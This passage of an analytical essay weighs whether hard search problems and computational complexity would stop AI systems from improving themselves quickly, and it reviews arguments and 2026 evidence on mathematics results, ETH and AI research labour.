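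Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon accept that P probably differs from NP, but reply that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, not anything like McDermott's condition. Such a program could fail on some 300-guest problems, as people do, and still be far better than people at science, engineering and AI research. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott agreed with this rebuttal. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to work as an argument against an explosion, though the rebuttal doesn't settle how far any real method can be extended.

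### What Chalmers puts in its place

McDermott also argued that gains in intelligence will reach a limit if they shrink exponentially. Chalmers replied that the original argument defines each generation as better than the previous one by at least a fixed amount. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether AI systems can keep producing such generations.

Chalmers replies that a method for building AI needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility, because it only has to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, and the smarter systems will then think of new methods. Improving a design by small changes, and keeping each change that helps, can lead to a design that no small change improves, even though better designs exist. Chalmers expects more intelligent designers to leap from one kind of design to another.

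The later generations depend on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: if a system is more intelligent by δ, the systems it can design are also more intelligent by δ. Chalmers thinks the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. He admits he has no knockdown argument that AI so far beyond human intelligence is possible.

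A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion: a superteacher could teach people to be even better teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". The parody argument fails partly because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may limit them all. AI design may well escape that limit, but someone has to show that it does.

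Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it doesn't account for how long each improvement takes, and neither does Good's argument. A designer that can escape a local optimum might need a thousand years to find a better design. So Chalmers has a good answer to McDermott, but not to the claim that the search takes exponentially longer at each level of intelligence.

### Programs that are expensive to find

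*Computation complexity of AGI design* makes that claim more exactly. In this LessWrong post, the user Squark argues that creating artificial general intelligence (AGI) from scratch may be computationally intractable, and bases the argument on a quantity called Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. To find the complexity of a program x:

1. Take any program p that produces x.
2. Add the length of p, in bits, to the base-2 logarithm of its running time.
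3. The lowest total for any p is the complexity of x.

A searcher that knows nothing about x and tries short, fast programs first needs very roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps, where n is this number of bits. At 100 bits that is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, and each further bit doubles it. Squark conjectures that more intelligent programs have higher complexity. If each level of intelligence added a fixed number of bits, C(I) would grow exponentially for such a searcher.

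The argument for the conjecture is an analogy. A general intelligence would be a "magic wand" that solves all problems, because people could delegate any problem to it, and in mathematics, single methods that powerful often turn out to be impossible. One commenter objects that people aren't magic wands, so human-level AI needn't be one. Squark replies that intelligence comes in degrees and that the difficulty of designing it grows very fast with the degree, but also calls the reasoning handwaving.

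A more basic problem is that high complexity makes something hard to find only if the search is blind. Long novels and large programs would also be hard to find that way, but people write them without searching through all possible texts because they already know a great deal about what they want. Another commenter points out that random sequences have the highest complexity of all and are trivial to produce, since any one will do. Likewise, a designer needs some program that is intelligent enough, not one particular program.

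Squark allows one way around the difficulty, copying the hard part of the human brain. Squark had reverse engineering in mind, but training a model on human writing also takes information from existing minds. The success of language models is therefore compatible with the post's main claim about the singularity, that going far beyond humans would require another hopeless search.

Some results already count against this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, systems in which a language model guides a search through programs. They found new mathematical constructions and algorithms that they couldn't have copied from anyone. Squark gave proving mathematical theorems as an example of the creativity that narrow AI lacked, and AI agents at OpenAI have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. However, discovering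 a proof isn't the same as discovering a better mind.

### Evolution as an existence proof

A well-known objection weakens the obvious reply to Squark, that the search can't be hopeless because evolution found the human mind without foresight. As Shulman and Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. If it evolves on only one suitable planet in 10<sup>20</sup>, every observer who evolved lives on one of those planets. Evolution's success would then give engineers little reason for optimism.

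Squark relies on this selection effect and tries to fit it to the history of life. If intelligence required a very lucky step, that step should have come at a roughly random point in the time available, so its arrival just before humans evolved from ape-like ancestors looks suspicious. Squark therefore divides intelligence into a hard part, which appeared by luck, and an easy part, which natural selection then improved quickly. Squark later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

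Other animals provide better evidence. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all fairly intelligent, and the last common ancestor that octopuses shared with the other two, and with humans, was something like a flatworm. Observers could exist on a planet without intelligent octopuses, so the selection effect doesn't explain them away so easily. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible interpretations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such an ancestor. The step from octopus or chimpanzee level to human level may be the hard one. Or the unlikely step may have come earlier, when the ancestor evolved an unusually extensible nervous system.

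Chalmers agrees that parallel evolution is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. He is also fairly sympathetic to the "self-indication assumption", a rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favours hypotheses with more observers. There are many more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the rule raises the probability of that hypothesis. Philosophers disagree about the rule, so the octopus's separately evolved intelligence is safer evidence. But it can't show that the last step to human intelligence was easy, let alone that the next step would be.

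### How training avoids trying everything

Neural network training is a more direct counterexample to the third step. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) considers a network with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible settings, a number with about three trillion digits. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a cube more than 10<sup>1 trillion</sup> kilometres wide.

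Developers find good settings in a space of this size by gradient descent:

1. The network starts with random parameters and makes predictions on a batch of examples.
2. The computer works out the loss on those predictions.
3. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, meaning how much the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. One pass backwards through the network computes all the slopes together.
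4. The computer moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It repeats the process with new examples, perhaps a million times.

Testing a random setting would show only whether that setting was good, but gradient descent uses slopes to find a useful direction for trillions of parameters in a single step. Trammell is arguing that more chips can't replace this sequence of steps, because each step starts from the result of the last.

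Good settings are also more numerous than the argument implies. Reordering the 1,000 units in one layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour. There are about 10<sup>2,567</sup> possible orderings, so every good setting has at least that many equivalents. Good settings are still a tiny fraction of all possible settings, but gradient descent needs to reach only one of them.

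Training a neural network is a hard search in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain three-unit network can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Developers still manage to train enormous networks because they accept an imperfect fit and their data are nothing like the worst case.

However, gradient descent only sets the parameters. Researchers still have to choose the network's structure, its data and the details of training, and they have no gradient to follow when deciding which new idea to try. With 50 yes-or-no choices there are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible recipes. If the choices don't affect one another, about 50 comparisons are enough to find the best recipe. If they interact in arbitrary ways, only trying every recipe is guaranteed to find it. Real choices probably fall somewhere in between. In the experiments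 by Gundlach and colleagues, combining improvements gained much less than their separate effects predicted, but enough that most individual experiments were still informative. Training is therefore strong evidence that exhaustive search isn't necessary, but much weaker evidence about how fast C(I) rises.

### A claimed proof that learning can't work

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They consider a developer who has samples of how humans behave in different situations and wants a program that picks suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. They argue that anyone who could always find such a program could also decide whether some small program predicts a set of data perfectly or no small program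 does noticeably better than guessing, a problem known to be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake. The proof requires a learner that can cope with any data an efficient program could generate, including the output of functions that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is much more regular than that. The same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones, but they can do both. Guerzhoy adds that real learning systems have built-in biases towards some patterns, which may happen to suit the problem.

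Selmer Bringsjord makes a similar leap from mathematics to minds. He argues that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so AI can never become vastly more intelligent. Chalmers replies that intelligence varies enormously within a single class, which probably contains mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein.

No one has proved that designing a better mind is NP-hard. Nobody has stated the problem in a form that matches real AI research and is precise enough to allow a proof. Such a proof would concern the hardest cases, and the design problems that researchers face might be easier. It would also mean that no polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved. According to the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, there is no viable approach to settling that question, and nobody can yet rule out an algorithm that solves satisfiability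 in quadratic time.

Even P ≠ NP wouldn't imply that the search takes exponential time, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. In October 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked, AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard form of satisfiability takes fully exponential time. But nothing in complexity theory guarantees that the next improvement will be feasible, and Guerzhoy says that the errors in the proof don't show that human-level AI is learnable.

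### Whether a better mind is easy to recognise

The comparison with NP assumes that a solution can be checked quickly. A guest list can be checked quickly against a set of conditions, but no such set exists for a better mind, so a developer has to test it.

In chess, testing whether a new program is better than the old one takes far more games when the improvement is small. If the true gain is 100 rating points, a developer needs about 50 games to be reasonably confident (at two standard errors) that the new program is better, ignoring draws. If the gain is 10 points, a tenth as large, the developer needs about 5,000 games, roughly a hundred times as many.

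If each test were a month-long research project instead of a game, 5,000 tests would take more than 400 years of work. Many copies could do the projects in parallel, but someone would still have to judge the results, and a weaker researcher may not be able to tell which of two research plans is better. According to *From AGI to ASI*, one reason self-improvement might fizzle out is that developers may be unable to scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough at the quality they need.

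Slow checking makes the analogy with NP too optimistic in one respect, since a designer could find a better mind and not notice. It also limits how far the success of gradient descent on text generalizes. Gradient descent works so well there because the text already contains the next word to check each prediction against, but judgement about which research to pursue has no comparable set of correct answers.

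However, the number of tests needed rises only as the inverse square of the gain, so it grows exponentially only if the gains shrink exponentially. Developers can also test changes in batches. If their effects added up, ten changes worth 10 points each would show up together in about 50 games, although the developers wouldn't know which changes had helped.

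## Whether hard search problems would hold back a more capable searcher

Some critics of the singularity expect a better mind to achieve little more than the one before it, however easy or hard it was to design. They argue that its problems would be so hard that even vastly more computing power would let it solve only slightly larger ones. This is a claim about W(I), the work supply in the self-improvement loop. If W hardly rises as the machines improve, even a small rise in the cost of research can stop the loop from accelerating.

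Gwern reconstructs the argument from Naam's essays and others like them, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, such as planning routes, proving theorems and playing Go, are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals do.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly larger reward.
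5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So one very capable AI makes little difference, and many of them together don't make much either.

Gwern thinks each of the first five premises is doubtful or false. The argument needs all of them, so it fails if any one is false. But its failure wouldn't show that a better searcher gains a lot. The size of the gain depends on how badly the premises fail and for which tasks.

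### What a thousand times more computing power buys

For a fixed algorithm, the arithmetic behind premise 3 is sound. Suppose a machine can just manage a problem of size 10,000, where the size might be the number of cities on a route or the number of variables in a puzzle. More computing power raises the limit as follows:

| Cost of a problem of size n | Limit with 1,000 times the computing power | Limit with a million times |
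|---|---|---|
| n² | 316,000 | 10 million |
| n³ | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 2<sup>√n</sup> | 12,100 | 14,400 |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 10,010 | 10,020 |

If solving a problem of size n takes n² steps, a thousandfold increase in computing power multiplies the largest solvable size by about 32. If it takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, each extra variable doubles the work. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so it allows about ten more variables whatever the starting size. The 2<sup>√n</sup> example is invented, though the work of finding the shortest tour of points on a flat map grows at roughly that rate.

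But a searcher can also improve by finding a better algorithm. In 2<sup>60</sup> steps (about 10<sup>18</sup>), an algorithm whose work doubles with each added variable can handle 60 variables, while one whose work grows by only 30% per variable can handle 158. To handle 158 variables in the same time with the first algorithm, the machine would have to be about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> times as fast. Premise 3 is therefore much more plausible for the same mind on a faster computer than for a mind that has better ideas.

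Growth rates also leave out constant factors and can be a poor guide at the sizes people care about. At size 10,000, an algorithm that takes 1.001<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 22,000, while one that takes n<sup>5</sup> steps needs 10<sup>20</sup>, even though only the first is exponential. Gwern points out that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude without changing its growth rate. Conversely, in October 2026 OpenAI released a method for multiplying n-by-n matrices in about n<sup>2.25</sup> steps, a better growth rate than any earlier method, but the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody had yet found a case in which it was faster in practice.

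### Hard problems that people already solve

NP-hardness concerns finding exact answers in every case, but an agent usually faces typical cases, and an answer close to the best one is often good enough.

Satisfiability is NP-hard, but according to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve it very efficiently in practice, although some practical cases still take exponential time. Gwern cites a planning program that translated a satellite-scheduling task into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The program found a solution in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single choice. An algorithm that needed 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n variables could not have solved a problem of this size. Practical problems tend to be structured so that fixing a few variables forces the values of many others.

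The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. Gwern reports that researchers have found the shortest route in cases with up to 85,900 cities. With 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has about 386,500 digits. By 2007, researchers had also found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum, or less than five kilometres on a journey of 10,000. They could tell how close it was without knowing the best route, because solving the problem with some of its rules relaxed gives a length that no real route can beat.

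This refutes the premise that people can solve hard problems only at small sizes. But it also suggests that a superhuman route planner would not achieve much, since it could shorten that tour by less than 0.05%. A better searcher gains most where existing methods are still far from the best possible answer.

Predicting protein structure used to be a hard search problem. Naam gave computational chemistry as an example of a problem that stays hard despite trillions of times more computing power per dollar, and said that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. In 2021, MIT Technology Review still listed protein folding among the problems that would become more tractable if P = NP. By then, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. DeepMind trained it on known structures and the sequences of related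 proteins, rather than having it simulate the physics exactly, and it works less well for proteins with few known relatives.

Natural proteins are also unusually easy cases. A cell has to fold them quickly, so evolution tends to weed out those that can't fold into a stable shape. Naam was right that exact simulation takes a great deal of computation, but he was wrong to infer that prediction would too.

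### When a small advantage is worth a lot

Gwern disputes the premise that small gains bring small rewards, arguing that a slight advantage can decide a contest. At his peak, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen was rated 2,882, and the program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016. Komodo would win about 94% of single games between them (ignoring draws), but about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% has a big advantage if the industry's profit margins are only a few percent.

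These examples all involve competitors, so they are good evidence that a slightly better AI could outcompete people, but not that it could do much more research. A research problem doesn't get easier when other researchers are slightly worse at it. If an AI system is 1% better at every part of research, it probably does about 1% more research. Whether such gains compound depends on how much harder the next improvement is.

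Gwern's comparison of animal brains is more useful. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, and a person has 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Hardly anyone would call a mouse 284 times as intelligent as a fly, so extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns in intelligence. Yet people can do far more than cats, including travel to the Moon. Results can therefore differ enormously even when returns in intelligence diminish, although Hanson would attribute much of the difference between people and cats to culture.

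### Walsh's argument and the problems that stay hard

Walsh argues that even exponential improvements in computers cannot overcome computational complexity. Suppose that computers double in speed every year. If solving a problem of size n takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, the largest size they can handle in a given time rises by one a year. Progress is slower still if they must try every route between n cities. Going from 20 cities to 21 multiplies the work by 20 and takes more than four years, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 takes about ten. Greater speed does not help with undecidable problems, such as telling for every possible program whether it will ever stop, because no algorithm can solve them.

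Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, and that much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case. But heuristics also have limits, and Walsh expects that a superhuman intelligence couldn't solve some classes of problems well, or even approximately.

AI systems have since proved some limits of this kind. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) lists ten results, one of which concerns the closest vector problem, the task of finding the point in a regular, many-dimensional grid that is nearest to a given target. The problem stays hard even if the answer may be farther from the target than the nearest point is, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of dimensions.

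Anthropic's model Claude proved a limit on computing the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a 13-by-13 table, it is the sum of more than six billion products. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that no procedure using only additions and multiplications can find the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table. No future intelligence will get round this theorem, but it applies only to exact values. If the table has no negative entries, a randomised algorithm from 2001 can approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

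Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict because small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially, which has little to do with search. If the errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times as accurately extends a forecast by only about 20 days, and real forecasts do worse because errors at small scales grow faster. A cleverer forecaster can't recover information that the measurements don't contain. Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Control may be possible where prediction isn't, as when a thermostat keeps correcting a room's temperature, but nobody can control the weather this way.

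Walsh is therefore right that some problems will be too hard for any machine, but they would limit the self-improvement loop only if AI research needed to solve them. Training a better model doesn't require computing the permanent of a large matrix exactly, for example. Unpredictability would be a more serious obstacle if developers had to build a new design at full size to find out how it performs. The smooth scaling curves for language models suggest that developers can often predict at least the loss in advance, though it is less clear that they can predict the skills that research requires.

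### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Arguments from complexity usually depend on conjectures about how fast the time needed to solve hard problems grows. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the form of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, there is some fixed ε above zero for which no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2<sup>εn</sup> steps.

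The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) allows algorithms that are much faster than trying every possible answer. A hundred variables have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of values, but an algorithm whose work grows by 30% per variable needs only about 250 billion steps, and such an algorithm is compatible with ETH. The hypothesis rules out an algorithm whose growth per variable eventually falls below every fixed percentage. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) therefore overstates ETH when it describes it as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The hypothesis had seemed a safe bet to many researchers in 2024, when Beame wrote in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that after more than 50 years of effort the best algorithms for satisfiability barely improved on brute force in the worst case.

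An internal OpenAI model found such an algorithm on 16 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, and OpenAI published it ten days later with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on the same day as OpenAI's, with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Both companies' algorithms count all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem in time

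2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

The O stands for a constant factor in the exponent. Apart from that constant, the algorithm divides the old exponent n by √log n / log log n, which grows without limit but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, this divisor is 1.03 for a million variables, 1.5 for 2<sup>100</sup> variables and 7.5 for 2<sup>10,000</sup>. Even at the last size, 1,000 times the computing power would let the algorithm handle only about 75 more variables, compared with ten under the old exponent.

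*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why the improvement is slow. Anthropic's algorithm turns the count into one enormous sum over the information that different parts of the problem share. It rewrites this as a combination of sums that take less computation, some added and some subtracted, then merges groups of parts and repeats the process. Each extra round divides the exponent by about √2 but squares the number of parts required. After ℓ rounds, the exponent has fallen by a factor of 2<sup>ℓ/2</sup>, while the number of parts has grown to about 2 to the power of 2<sup>ℓ</sup>. The factor by which the exponent falls therefore grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of parts.

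As a result, the algorithm has no practical use. Majdoddin calculates that, with one condition per variable, the bound in Anthropic's paper beats the best earlier methods only above about 2<sup>33,858</sup> conditions. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to about 2<sup>420</sup>, still far more than the roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, no algorithm that merges parts this way can gain anything below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables, so better engineering won't help. OpenAI's algorithm gives an advantage only at even larger sizes.

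### What the refutation changes

Researchers had used ETH in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* cites one of them, Daniel Lokshtanov, as saying that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old results survive, with very slightly smaller exponents, if researchers assume the older Satisfiability Hypothesis instead. That hypothesis rules out any algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>n^c</sup> steps, where c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are slower than that once n is large enough. If the hypothesis is true, the invented running time of 2<sup>√n</sup> is impossible for 3-SAT.

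The theoretical saving extends well beyond 3-SAT. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, proves that if a machine can check a proposed solution in t steps, finding one takes less than exponential time in t. But t can be larger than the natural size of the problem. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), problems whose solution must be a connected network don't obviously benefit. Describing the connections naturally takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n is more than the new algorithms save.

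P versus NP remains unsolved. If P = NP, the exponent for 3-SAT could be a fixed multiple of log n, whereas the new algorithms have only brought it slightly below n. With a million variables, their exponent is still near a million, while P = NP could bring it down to some multiple of 20. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that almost no one outside the field would see immediate consequences. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, agreed that the result was theoretical but thought it could make much more efficient computing possible in many settings.

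A better searcher therefore can't solve noticeably larger 3-SAT problems than it could before October. The refutation is more interesting as an example of research, because AI systems found an algorithm that specialists had missed for 27 years. An argument based on an unproved limit holds only if no future researcher, human or machine, finds a way around that limit.

### How AI search has done in mathematics

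Gwern's list of supposedly intractable tasks includes theorem proving. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, once argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that people who can make progress on hard problems won't run out of work, at least for now. Gwern answered that chess and Go are also computationally hard, and that machines had already beaten people at both.

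Machines have since made rapid progress in mathematics as well. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Researchers and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The new rate is more than 60 times the average over that earlier period.

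djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which suit a fast machine because it can try many candidates and a single success settles the question.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better searcher can solve only slightly larger problems. Finding proofs is intractable in the worst case, but many of the problems mathematicians care about evidently aren't worst cases. The methods also do more than try possibilities faster. *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (The Decoder, 2026) describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem in Ramsey theory in April 2026. Ramsey theory studies the patterns that any large enough structure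 must contain. The team combined satisfiability solvers with code from language models and formal proof checking.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems they were given, or 9%, using on average about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with its public models. OpenAI hasn't said which problems its agents failed to solve, and nobody knows whether those need ten times as much search or ten billion times as much.

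Suppose the difficulty of the 4,000 problems is spread evenly over 30 orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase in search covers three of those orders and solves another 400 problems, even if it would allow only ten more variables in any single puzzle. So a more capable searcher could solve many more problems even if difficulty grows exponentially with a puzzle's size. But the next 400 problems would need another thousandfold increase, so steady progress would require exponentially growing search. If most of the unsolved problems are at the hard end, the next increase would solve far fewer.

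djbinder's analysis counts only the first burst of results. Some of the 32 probably came from a backlog of problems that the new systems could solve as soon as anyone tried them. If most of them did, the number of new solutions should fall sharply over the next year or two, even while the systems keep improving.

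## What AI research labour costs and how much of the work it does

AI's results in mathematics are only indirect evidence about the work supply, W(I), because a self-improvement loop requires research on AI itself. W depends on how many AI systems the available computers can run as researchers and how much of a researcher's job those systems can do. A single company could probably run a very large number of them, but they can't yet do the whole job.

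### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce one company could run if its systems were as good at AI research as human experts:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day.
2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day.
3. Dividing the daily supply by the tokens per researcher-day gives 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>, or about 20 million researchers.

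The estimate of 20 million tokens per researcher-day could be off by about a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. If they cost 100 times as much, the estimate falls from 20 million to 200,000. Costs could be that high at first, since the newest models have been getting more expensive to run even as the price of any fixed level of capability falls. The estimate also assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for research and none for customers.

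Current spending suggests that the low end of the range is safer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. A news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. That is about $420 per agent-workday. The 500,000 tokens in the estimate would cost only $12.50 at an assumed price of $25 per million. Most of the difference may come from reading, because agents repeatedly reread long files and logs, and the estimate counts only the tokens they write. At $420 per agent-workday, the same computers would support about 600,000 agents. This check is crude, since list prices aren't the cost of running the agents, and an agent may do more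 or less in eight hours than a person.

Copies may also hinder one another's work. If output rises only as the square root of the number of researchers, 20 million copies would produce about 63 times as much as a human staff of 5,000, despite being 4,000 times as numerous.

### Cheap hours and expensive progress

An hour of AI labour can be very cheap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

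METR has tried to price progress rather than hours of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* explains the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR applied the metric to a public contest whose goal is to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best two improved the program by about 1% and 1.5%.

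The agents started from a program that people had already optimized heavily, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result is a problem for the workforce estimate. Cunningham and colleagues note that gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, probably because the agents had used up the easy improvements. If AI copies all stop at the same point, a million of them add much less to W than a million researchers who keep finding improvements.

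### How long a task AI can finish

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and fitting a curve to the model's success rate at each task length. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

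Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the older tasks are unlike real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. That seems too strong, because success on real research tasks has also been rising, but the objection is a good reason not to take "27 hours" literally.

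According to OpenAI's workplace figures, agents in October finished an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore probably under three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

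Naam is right about the level, but task length may not be the main obstacle. Doubling the length of a task cut agents' success rate only from 46% to 35%. The type of task mattered far more, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise since then may come from researchers learning what to delegate. For example, if agents consistently completed 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 5% to 43% would double the overall success rate from 23% to 46%. Such a large shift in seven months is possible, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

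OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in researchers' sessions with agents. An AI classifier judged the outcomes.

### Who leads the work and who chooses the experiments

Anthropic's figure of 26% for August instead measures the share of AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision. Anthropic's own models rated who was leading, so the figure depends on their judgement. It also doesn't show whether the other 74% contains the most important decisions.

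The amount of code is an even weaker guide. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour in August, but high-level planning made up a tiny part of their output.

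Many people expect AI to lack the skill of choosing what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case, so differences in coding skill couldn't explain the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The test doesn't measure how well participants choose research problems, because they all received ready-made tasks.

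AI did worse when it had to judge whole research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work, so the test doesn't show how often the model or the researchers were right.

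The results of Anthropic's own test of judgement depend heavily on which decisions it includes. Researchers picked 129 moments when a person had led a session off course and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then compared Claude's choice with the person's. In April 2026, the best Claude model's choice was judged better 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models' choices were judged better only about 20% of the time.

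### Why the last tenth of the work matters

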